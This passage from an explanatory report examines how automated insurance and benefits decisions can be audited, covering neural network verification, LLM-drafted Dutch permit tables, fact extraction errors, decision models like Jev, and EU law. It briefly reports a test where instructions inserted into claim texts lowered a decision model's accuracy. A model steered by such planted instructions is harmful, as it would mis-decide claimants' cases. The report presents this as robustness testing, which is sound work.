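| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | not given |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
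| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

The whole set took about ten days of computing. On eight simpler test questions, Z3, a general-purpose solver, solved none within four hours each, while Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds for each.

In the counterexample to property 8, the network disagreed with the original table. This was a real fault, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. An auditor who finds a violation should therefore also ask whether the property was the right one to require.

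### From days to seconds

Verification tools have improved a lot since then, and they compete every year on a shared set of problems. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in 2026. The 2026 competition included 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

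One of the three, PyRAT, proved property 1 for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. It took 10 seconds on property 6, compared with 50 hours in 2017, and found a violation of property 7 in less than two seconds. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, but the best tools also work differently from Reluplex. They calculate upper and lower limits for the whole network at once, usually on a graphics processor, and split the problem only where those limits are too loose.

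Fraud models often have more than five inputs. Two tools answered all 1,080 questions about small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, within the limit of 20 seconds each. For some much larger image classifiers, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 questions. Such tools can probably check a small network that takes ordinary claim columns as input, but may not be able to check one that takes photographs of damaged cars.

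The tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, got 94 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, got one penalty, on a set of problems its own team had designed to catch false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, got none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it. Confirming that no counterexample exists is harder, because the competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that other software can check. For now, an auditor should run at least two independently developed tools.

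### Which claims rules have this form?

Some rules about a fraud score translate directly into a range of inputs and a forbidden output. Others compare two claims, and some don't translate at all:

| Rule | Can a solver check it? |
|---|---|
| No claim under 50 euros scores 0.8 or more | yes |
| The score never rises when the amount falls and nothing else changes | yes, with two copies of the model |
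| Changing only the postcode never moves the score by more than 0.05 | yes, with two copies of the model |
| The insurer refers at most 5% of small claims | no, because it depends on which claims arrive |
| The insurer refuses only care that is not medically necessary | no |

The rule about amounts is an example of monotonicity. Write *a* and *a*′ for two amounts and *v* for all the other inputs. The rule is then:

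for every permitted *a*, *a*′ and *v*: if *a*′ ≤ *a*, then *s*(*a*′, *v*) ≤ *s*(*a*, *v*).

The two-unit network breaks it. A claim for 1,000 euros scores 0.5, but a claim for 600 euros scores 0.7.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that regulators already impose monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, and shows that checking it takes the same kind of solver as other properties of a network. Until recently, it was awkward to write this check as a query. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the old standard format could not refer to the same network twice, so users had to merge two copies into one file. The new version lets a query refer to the same network twice.

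Monotonicity is also harder to prove than a property of one small region, because it has to hold across the whole range of inputs. An insurer can make the proof easier when it designs the model:

- **Train until the proof succeeds.** *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes training a network with a penalty for non-monotonic behaviour and increasing the penalty until the network passes the check.
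- **Restrict the weights.** If no weight is negative and no unit's output falls when its input rises, the network is monotonic. An auditor only has to look at the signs. In the two-unit network, the weight of −1.5 causes the problem. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) warns that such networks can express less, and proposes a more flexible design.
- **Check a boosted-tree model one tree at a time.** If no tree's output falls when an input rises, neither does their sum. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) used this on a 100-tree model of ground movement in earthquakes. Each tree took under a second, whereas checking the whole model at once took 480 seconds.

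The tree-by-tree check can raise a false alarm, since the other trees may make up for one that fails. An auditor would then have to check the whole model.

"Medically necessary" can't be checked this way because nobody has defined it as a range of inputs. "Directly ahead" can be defined as a range of distances and angles, but whether a patient could practically get care at home depends on facts that may not be in any column. Making the physician's finding an input, as in the table for nursing stays, doesn't help because the solver can't examine the judgment behind it.

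The aircraft proofs have a similar limit. They show that the networks give certain advice in certain situations. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that drones following the advice would avoid collisions.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The correct answer is 1, but a computer working from left to right in standard double precision can get 0, because that format can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. The same network can therefore return slightly different scores on two machines that add the numbers in different orders.

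Reluplex had this problem too. It monitored its rounding errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT has a mode that always rounds its limits outward, so they contain the true real-number result. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) notes that this mode is slower and runs only on ordinary processors. The mode also doesn't account for rounding by the insurer's server.

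For a fraud score, a safety margin would deal with most of this. To show that small claims stay below 0.8, the auditor could prove that they stay below 0.79, a gap that should be far larger than ordinary rounding errors. A margin is less reassuring if the insurer has a reason to cheat. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against inputs or networks built to exploit rounding errors.

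Rounding hardly matters for the proof about the insurer's four-row table. If rounding moves a score from 0.8 to 0.7999, the outcome for a small claim on an active policy changes from "refer" to "pay", and neither is a denial.

### The cost compared with checking a table

The original ACAS Xu table had 120 million rows, far too many for a person to read, but software could have checked a property like "never advise 'clear' when the intruder is directly ahead" by going through them once. The networks take up about a thousandth of the space, but that does not necessarily make them easier to audit. Katz and colleagues proved that checking them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

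The proof about automatic denials needed only the insurer's table. To verify a network, the auditor needs the exact model file, a tool that supports the network's type of units, and a new proof for every version. A vendor that sells fraud scores may refuse to share the file, but it could run the checks itself under the auditor's supervision.

A proof about a small network can now take seconds, so computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid the proof. It still makes sense to put a ban on automatic denials in the table, where the proof is simplest, and to verify the network only for rules about the score itself, such as monotonicity.

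## Dutch permit rules and language models that write or feed decision tables

A ban on automatic denials protects claimants only if the decision table states the rule correctly and receives correct inputs. Organisations have started to use language models to write the rules from legal text and to extract the inputs from documents. Dutch permit rules are a good test of how well models write rules, because the Dutch government publishes both the law and the DMN tables that people wrote from it.

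### The Dutch permit portal

The Dutch Environment and Planning Act regulates activities that affect the physical environment, such as discharging cooling water or putting up a wind turbine. Residents and businesses use an online portal, the Omgevingsloket, to check whether an activity needs a permit, apply for one or notify the authorities. The portal uses DMN models to determine whether a permit is needed.

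In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) collected 95 of these models and the legal articles linked to them. Fifty determine whether an activity is exempt, follows general rules, requires a notification or requires a permit. The other 45 check whether a notification or permit application meets the submission requirements. The average model has about 10 inputs and 66 rules, and about 90% of the rules test a single condition.

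One of the models determines whether someone who plans a wind turbine has to notify the authorities before building it. It asks four yes-or-no questions, and its logic fits in five rows:

| Row | Generates electricity | Rotor wider than 2 metres | In a wind farm of three or more turbines | In the North Sea | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | - | - | - | no |
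| 3 | yes | no | - | - | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | - | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

A farmer who wants a single turbine with a five-metre rotor on land matches row 1 and has to notify the authorities. With a 1.5-metre rotor, the farmer would match row 3 and would not have to notify them. The four questions have 16 combinations of answers. Rows 1 to 5 cover 1, 8, 4, 2 and 1 of them respectively, so the table is complete and has no overlaps.

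The official model is longer because each answer first passes through its own table, which returns it unchanged. In the 95 models combined, about half of the nodes only pass on an answer in this way.

### Can a language model write these tables?

Graus gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, the legal text for each of the 95 decision models and asked it to write the model. The prompt always included one official model as an example. Some prompts also included labels marking who does what to whom in the legal text, a list of the official model's inputs and outputs, or both. Graus ran each of the four versions of the prompt five times per decision model, for a total of 95 × 4 × 5 = 1,900 attempts.

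Graus compared the shape of each generated diagram with the official one on a scale from 0 to 1. For the versions with fixed inputs and outputs, Graus also ran both models on the same test cases:

| GPT-5.1 received | Similarity, permit and notification duties | Similarity, submission requirements | Same result as the official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal text | 0.315 | 0.356 | not tested |
| text and labels | 0.320 | 0.430 | not tested |
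| text, inputs and outputs | 0.433 | 0.549 | 51.3% |
| text, labels, inputs and outputs | 0.432 | 0.551 | 53.1% |

Listing the inputs and outputs raised the similarity by 37% for one group and 54% for the other. A legal expert can write such a list without knowing DMN, and the list stops the language model from adding its own questions. Without the list, GPT-5.1 produced models with about one and a half times as many inputs as the official ones.

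The last column covers 58 models for which Graus could try every combination of answers, 13,080 in total. Results varied a lot between runs. In the best of the five runs for each model, 19 of the 58 matched the official model in every case and 29 in at least 90% of cases. But an agency writing tables for a new law couldn't pick the best run this way, because it has no official model to compare against.

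The average may understate what language models can do now. Graus turned off GPT-5.1's reasoning, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. Many of the official decision models in the test also contained a placeholder that always returns false and has little to do with the law.

High agreement can also mislead when one answer is rare, as with fraud. A table with "no" in every row would agree with the wind turbine table on 15 of its 16 combinations.

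### A complete table that misstates the law

If a language model misreads the wind-farm condition and swaps "yes" and "no" throughout that column, the new table still covers all 16 combinations exactly once, so a check for gaps and overlaps finds no error. It also gives the same result as the official table for 14 of them. But under the new table, the farmer has no duty to notify, and notification is required for every turbine in a wind farm on land if the rotor is wide enough.

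The check misses this because it compares the rows with each other and with the permitted inputs, but not with the law. Structural similarity to the official model is also weak evidence that a generated model is correct. For the submission requirements on wind turbine noise, one generated model had a similarity of 0.85 to the official one but gave the same result in only 30% of cases. For alarm systems, a generated model with a similarity of 0.37 gave the same result in every case. It had left out two questions whose answers could never change the outcome.

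If an auditor has a table they trust, software can list every combination of answers on which it differs from the table being checked. For a new law there may be no trusted table, but an agency could still look for inconsistencies. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had a language model turn statutes from two Texas codes into logic, translate the logic back into ordinary language and turn that text into logic again. A solver then compared the two formal versions. A disagreement shows that at least one translation went wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a misreading in the first translation can carry through to the second formal version.

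Somebody who knows the law still has to review the result, and how it is presented can greatly affect their accuracy. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to access rules for cloud computing systems. On the hardest task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when reviewers had a summary of the requests the rules actually allowed. For the faulty wind turbine table, such a summary might read "only turbines in wind farms on land require notification". A lawyer would probably notice the mistake sooner in that sentence than in the table's five rows.

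### Solver errors and translation errors

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services, compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which the company's experts can review and correct.
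2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into logic. By default, the service continues only if all three translations agree.
3. A solver works out whether the answer follows from the rules.

The third step is very reliable. In one example, a chatbot told a senior that $35.40 was not enough to enter a park in the low season. The solver found that the visitor could get in for $35.34 by buying 15 discount credits. Two Claude models that checked the same answer had wrongly accepted it.

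The solver can only check the formulas it receives, though. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-answer pairs, three times each, using policy rules that nobody had reviewed. It wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions. A correct solver never approves a conclusion that doesn't follow from its formulas, so these errors presumably came from the translation into formulas, unless some of the test labels were wrong.

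The researchers report this result as 99.4% "soundness", a measure on which a service that approved nothing would score 100%. This service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and 5.6% of the 179 answers it approved were wrong. That may be acceptable if people handle everything the service doesn't approve, but it doesn't guarantee that every approved answer is right.

The researchers also studied Ryanair's refund policy. The translation had turned a general statement, that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operates get no refund, into a rule without exceptions. Another rule gave a refund to anyone denied boarding, so a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated was both entitled and not entitled to one. In a decision table, these rules would be overlapping rows with different outcomes, which a mechanical check can find. If the translation had left out the rule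 for denied boarding, the check would have found no contradiction and the passenger would have lost the refund.

After experts spent several hours correcting the rules, wrong approvals on a test with 62 answers fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The experts also found that the policy does not make clear whether passengers who took a flight delayed by at least five hours may still get a refund. Neither they nor a solver could settle this question, which only the airline or a court can decide.

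### Extracting facts and choosing branches

A mistake in a rule affects every claim that the rule covers, while one in an input affects a single claim and nobody can find it by reading the rules.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions*, built a pricing system for a state-owned tourism company. Almost all of its orders arrive as screenshots of chat messages. The system handles them like this:

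1. A language model extracts the dates, the group size and the items ordered, such as a cable car ride. Staff can correct these facts.
2. Ordinary code works out which bundles could contain these items and removes price policies that don't apply to the date or customer.
3. The language model reads the conditions in the remaining policies and chooses the branch that fits the order.
4. Ordinary code takes the price from that branch and calculates the total.

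Over six months the system processed 3,960 orders, and the team handling them shrank from 15–20 people to three. Zhang and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Screenshot orders in which staff edited the items | 1,842 of 3,842 (47.9%) |
| Unit prices that matched the company's records | 2,214 of 2,598 (85.2%) |
| "Fatal" numeric errors | none in 2,598 |

A fatal error means an invalid unit, a wrong sum or a price that is in no approved policy. Choosing the wrong branch does not count. The system therefore never returned an unapproved price, but it returned the wrong approved price 384 times. In some of these cases, the order qualified for several prices, and the right one depended on evidence missing from the message, such as a military ID. In others, the software had misread the text in the screenshot.

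The 47.9% is not the language model's error rate, because the people who place orders often forget items or change their plans. The 85.2% is probably inflated, because it covers only orders where staff had neither corrected the items nor switched to another policy, and where the dates and group size matched the records.

If an insurer uses a language model only to extract facts, the DMN table still finds the matching row. If the model instead chose the row in the insurer's four-row table, it could pick row 1 for a customer with an active policy and deny the claim. The proof that the table never does this assumes that software tests the cells of each row, so it would no longer hold. The insurer could restore the guarantee by having ordinary code check the chosen row's conditions before applying the outcome.

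### How often do models get the facts of a claim right?

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University, tests six language models on 3,780 made-up motor, property and health claims. Each claim comes with about 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer disclosed the risks truthfully. Claims experts wrote the logic that turns the correct answers into a payment.

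GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the individual questions, with 95.5% right, but it answered every question correctly in only 36.9% of claims. That is about what we would expect if its mistakes were independent, since 0.955²³ is roughly 35%. Not every mistake would change a table's outcome. For example, if the policy has lapsed, the insurer denies the claim whatever caused the damage.

In a sample, human experts answered 94.0% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than the best model did. According to the benchmark, they also got every question right in 92.5% of claims. Both figures can be true only if nearly all the experts' mistakes fell in a few claims, which seems odd.

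The researchers asked the models separately whether the insurer should pay and how much. GPT-5.6 Sol got the decision right in 80.1% of claims, and both the decision and the amount in 69.7%. In three fifths of its correct decisions, it had answered at least one of the detailed questions wrongly, and an auditor who looked only at outcomes would miss those errors.

The benchmark also contains pairs of claims that differ in a few facts. Even when a model got the first amount right and judged all the changed rules correctly, it got the second amount wrong in 9–19% of cases. A decision table and an ordinary calculation would avoid any of these errors that came from combining facts or doing arithmetic. This is a good reason to use a language model to answer the factual questions and explicit rules to calculate the payment.

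### A misread accident date

Suppose a customer's policy started on 15 March 2026. They have an accident on 3 April, claim 400 euros, and write the accident date on the form as 03/04/2026.

1. A language model reads the form and takes the date in the American order, as 4 March.
2. Ordinary code compares 4 March with the start of the policy and sets "policy active" to "no".
3. The claim matches row 1 of the four-row table, and the insurer denies it.

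With the right date and a fraud score of 0.12, the claim would have matched row 2 and the insurer would have paid. The proof about the table still holds, because it covers only claims with "policy active" set to "yes". But the customer gets an automatic denial under an active policy, which the insurer promised would never happen.

A log showing the date 2026-03-04 and row 1 would look consistent. An auditor would need the original form to find the mistake, so the insurer should keep a link from each extracted value to the place in the document where the model found it.

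Such errors can harm many people even if they are rare. If the model misreads one date in 200, and one in ten of those misreadings puts the date outside the policy period, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year will wrongly deny 50 of them.

The insurer can protect customers in the table itself by asking whether a person has confirmed the date. This splits row 1 in two:

| Row | Policy active on extracted date | Date confirmed by a person | Amount | Fraud score | Outcome |
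|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | yes | any | any | deny |
| 1b | no | no | any | any | refer |

Now the auditor can treat an unconfirmed date as a free variable. A date the model extracts cannot cause a denial until a person has checked it, and this check is needed only for claims that the insurer would otherwise deny. A misread date could still lead the insurer to pay for an uninsured accident by placing it inside the policy period.

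If a reliable record exists, the insurer should use it instead of the model's reading. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a prototype for commercial insurance underwriting with "hard stop" rules, which always send an application to a person when triggered. These rules use values that software extracted from the application, such as a driver's traffic violations. If the software misses the violations, or the applicant leaves them out, the rule is not triggered. The researchers plan to connect the rules to verified data from outside sources.

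### The 2026 decision models

In September 2026 a company called TypeSafe released Jev, which it presented as a new kind of model for making decisions inside software. The user supplies some data, a question or rule in words, and a fixed list of answers. Jev returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. Cloudflare and OpenAI soon released very similar products, called Clef and GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

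Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Decision Models*, define such a model as a function

*p*(*y* | *c*, *q*, *Y*),

where *c* is the data, *q* is the question or rule, *Y* is the list of allowed answers and *y* is one of them. An insurer might supply a customer's message, ask "Does this message report a theft?" and allow "yes", "no" and "unclear". The model might return 0.91, 0.03 and 0.06.

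These models are fast because they read the input once and do not write out any reasoning. In one test, a decision took 41 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds when the underlying language model reasoned first. But on multi-step questions about dates and comparisons of numbers, three language models got only 56–66% right in a single pass, compared with 98–100% with reasoning. An insurer should therefore get the accident date and let the decision table check whether it falls within the policy period, rather than asking such a model to decide.

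In TypeSafe's refund example, described in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the limit.

### What an auditor gains from a fixed list of answers

A model's output is easy to connect to a decision table if the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. If the answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear", the table needs a column with three values, and software can check that every value leads to an outcome. If the model wrote free text, another program would first have to interpret it.

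The list of possible answers can also enforce a constraint. If an insurer asks a decision model to choose between "pay" and "refer", the model cannot deny a claim, even if it misreads the message. If "deny" is on the list, an auditor who treats the answer as a free variable has to assume that the model could deny any claim.

The probabilities help to decide which cases a person should see. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) gave four decision models the same data in different formats, such as sentences instead of a list of values. Only 1–3% of the most confident quarter of each model's row classifications changed under any such rewrite. But confidence was a poor guide to correctness. On two of the three tasks, 17–23% of all decisions were wrong in every format, and the models were almost as confident in these as in those that were right in every format, so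 sending only doubtful cases to a person would miss most of these errors.

### What an auditor loses without rows

A decision model can also apply a whole rule that an insurer would otherwise put in a table. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, tested this with a policy for grading computer incidents from 0 to 3. As a DMN table with the First hit policy, it would look like this:

| Row | Confirmed data loss | Main function | Workaround | Users affected | Grade |
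|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | - | - | - | 3 |
| 2 | - | blocked | no | all | 3 |
| 3 | - | blocked | no | some | 2 |
| 4 | - | blocked | yes | - | 1 |
| 5 | - | degraded | - | - | 1 |
| 6 | - | - | - | - | 0 |

The models received this policy in words. Jev graded all 50 test cases correctly, as did seven of the other ten systems. This is a strong result because the cases came in pairs designed to differ in a fact that matters to the decision.

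A score of 50 out of 50 doesn't show that Jev always follows the policy. If the cases were independent, a model that was wrong 5.8% of the time would still get all 50 right about once in 20 attempts. An auditor can use the decision table to prove that confirmed data loss always gets grade 3, but Jev has no row for data loss to inspect. TypeSafe also hasn't published how Jev works internally, so an auditor could not try to verify it the way small neural networks for aircraft have been verified.

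An audit also becomes harder to repeat. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers, reports a test in which 4 of 510 labels from Jev changed when the researchers resent identical requests. In 2.4 million answers, Jev never completely ruled out an option by giving it a probability of zero. An insurer should store the original response with each claim, because asking again may not reproduce it.

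Shuffling or reversing the columns of the data would make no difference to a decision table, but in the experiments of Zhang, Ye and Zha it changed 15–23% of each model's row classifications. Accuracy often changed very little, because the reordering corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. An insurer that reordered the fields in its claims software might therefore see the same accuracy even though many customers got a different decision.

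Claimants also write some of the text that the model reads. Zhang and Qi altered 35 cases by changing characters or inserting instructions. Jev had answered all 35 originals correctly but got only 26 of the altered versions right, while GPT-6 Sol, using some reasoning, got all 35 altered versions right. A sentence added to a claim form cannot change a decision table's rows, but it may change the facts that a model extracts for the table.

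For a policy as clear as the one for incidents, the insurer can use both a decision model and a table. The model can answer the factual questions, such as whether a message reports data loss, and the table's six rows can turn the answers into a grade.

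## What courts and regulators can inspect: the SCHUFA ruling, the EU AI Act and US insurance examinations

In 2023 the European Union's highest court rejected an argument by SCHUFA, a company that sells credit scores, that it only produced a score and did not make the decision. An insurer that keeps its fraud model separate from its decision table might make a similar argument about the model.

### The SCHUFA ruling

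Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

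A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, applies three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring did.
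3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

SCHUFA's score therefore counted as a decision. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

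The result in SCHUFA depends heavily on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description, in which lenders draw "strongly" on the score. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as a decision.

Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to have a human look at the case, give their view and contest the decision. For health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European health insurer whose software denies claims based on diagnosis codes therefore can't rely on the contract alone.

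### Applying the ruling to a fraud score

Suppose the insurer with the four-row table buys its fraud score from a vendor. The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, so its application to fraud scores is a matter of interpretation, but the likely answer depends on what happens to a high-scoring claim:

| What happens to the claim | Is the vendor's score a decision? |
|---|---|
| The table denies it | very likely |
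| The table refers it, and employees deny nearly all such claims | probably |
| The table refers it, and employees often pay such claims | less likely, because the score mainly causes a delay |

The second and third cases can have identical tables, so to tell them apart an auditor would have to count how often employees deny referred claims. A high denial rate might mean only that the model is good at finding fraud, but the CJEU's reasoning did not depend on whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate. The insurer could measure the score's influence by hiding it from employees in a random half of referrals, as with UnitedHealth's predictions.

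The SCHUFA ruling matters less if the insurer runs its own model. The insurer then has all the information it needs to explain the decision, and an automatic denial is its own decision no matter how many programs were involved.

Article 22 can also apply to a table with no learned model. Row 1 automatically denies every claim on a lapsed policy, and losing a payment is probably a significant effect. The insurer could argue that this check is necessary for the contract, but it would still have to let the customer contest the denial with a person. The insurer's own constraint doesn't require this, because it covers only active policies. The right would help the customer whose accident date was misread by a language model, since an employee could check the original form.

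### Would handing over the table be a sufficient explanation?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that any further details were a trade secret.

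A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges of data that receive the same value

This is essentially a scorecard with CK's entries marked. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the answer.

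In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, however complicated the system is, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

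The insurer's four-row table would fail this test if it had the extra row that denies small claims scoring at least 0.95. A customer who received the table and a score of 0.96 would know which row applied, but not which of their data produced the score.

A scorecard works better. Suppose an insurer used the small scorecard from earlier and automatically denied claims with 6 points or more. The customer with a three-week-old policy, one earlier claim and a 900-euro loss gets exactly 6. Software can work out which single changes would have avoided the denial:

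| If this had been different | Points |
|---|---|
| No earlier claim in the past two years | 5 |
| A claim of 700 euros or less | 5 |
| A policy between one and twelve months old | 4 |

The insurer could list these changes in a short letter. It could also enclose the scorecard, which has only nine entries. But a table with 1,500 rows would probably be the kind of detailed description that the CJEU found inadequate. For a neural network, the insurer could search for such changes by querying the model. A solver like the ones used on the aircraft networks might then confirm that no smaller change would have altered the decision.

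The claimant still can't tell whether the letter is true. CK had good reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet told her, and the CJEU held that the agency must explain any difference between the result it described and the one it used. An auditor with the scorecard and the stored inputs could recalculate the result.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

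This route could suit an insurer that fears fraudsters would learn how to stay below a threshold. The insurer could show the authority the complete scorecard and ask to give the claimant only the reasons for the denial. But the authority would have to agree, and the claimant must still receive a useful explanation.

The Minnesota court refused to give the patients suing UnitedHealth the source code because it wasn't relevant to whether the company had broken a promise about who would decide claims. The GDPR, by contrast, gives claimants a right to an explanation, and they don't need to show that the company broke a contract.

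### Is a decision table an AI system?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from this definition systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but include fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions.

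This seems to match DMN's split between tables and learned models, but several cases are hard to place:

| Component | Likely status under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The four-row table, written by the insurer's staff | outside |
| A fraud model using boosted trees or a neural network | inside |
| A scorecard fitted by logistic regression | disputed |
| A table extracted from a trained decision tree | probably inside, because people did not define its rules |
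| A table that a language model drafted and a lawyer approved | unclear |

An auditor could therefore find two identical tables with different legal status, depending on who or what produced the rows.

Expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have written down, also complicate the definition of AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts them as AI and mentions "matching" and "chaining" among their operations. A DMN engine also matches inputs to rows and passes results from one table to the next. But elsewhere the guidelines refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal blog's commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples.

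The passage on logistic regression is also ambiguous. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Data Protection Report took this to mean that regression itself might be excluded, and expected financial firms to welcome the exclusion because they use regression in life and health underwriting. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues instead that a regression used to decide who may receive public benefits falls within the Act.

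ICCL has the better argument. The exclusion covers systems that make a calculation more efficient, and a score that determines whether someone gets a benefit does more than that. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle the question.

Putting a decision table on top of a learned model is unlikely to take the whole system outside the EU AI Act, because the model still infers its score from data. An insurer could more plausibly argue that a separate table, such as one that checks only whether a policy is active, is ordinary software.

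### Which insurance and benefits systems are high-risk?

Even if a system is AI, it may have few duties under the Act. The heaviest apply to uses on a high-risk list, Annex III:

| Use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or reducing or withdrawing them | yes, if a public authority uses the system or someone uses it on the authority's behalf |
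| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | yes |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | yes, except to detect financial fraud |
| Setting prices for car or home insurance | no |
| Deciding private insurance claims or checking them for fraud | not listed |

The EU AI Act's high-risk list therefore generally doesn't cover private claims handling. A private health insurer's pricing model is high-risk, but the model that flags the same customer's claims for denial usually isn't. This is odd because patients may lose far more from a denied claim than from a higher premium.

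There are exceptions. A company that decides benefits claims for a public authority is covered. A private insurer's tool could also be high-risk for another reason, such as being designed to infer claimants' emotions from the videos they submit. An insurer that reuses a claims score to set a customer's health premium would bring the score into the pricing category.

### Logs, documents and deadlines

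Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The documentation covers the system's general logic, main design choices, data, testing and human oversight. The developer must keep it for ten years, and the system must automatically record events while it runs.

The EU AI Act normally requires developers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That can be too short for a disputed claim. Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna over a vitamin D test took seven months from the blood test to the independent reviewer's decision, and a court case takes much longer. The Act also doesn't require logs to identify the table row that produced each decision. A benefits agency should still record the row, the inputs and the versions of the table and model, and keep them until the time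 for appeals has passed.

Authorities can see more than claimants. They may examine the documentation and, where necessary, the training and test data. They can also demand the source code of a high-risk system if tests or audits have not been enough and they need the code to check compliance.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including benefits and insurance pricing. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

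Some older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer, because the Act has a "grandfathering" clause for systems already on the market by a cut-off date. Before the postponement, the European Commission gave that date as 2 August 2026. The GDPR already applies, so a claimant can demand an explanation of an automated decision.

### How US examiners ask about AI

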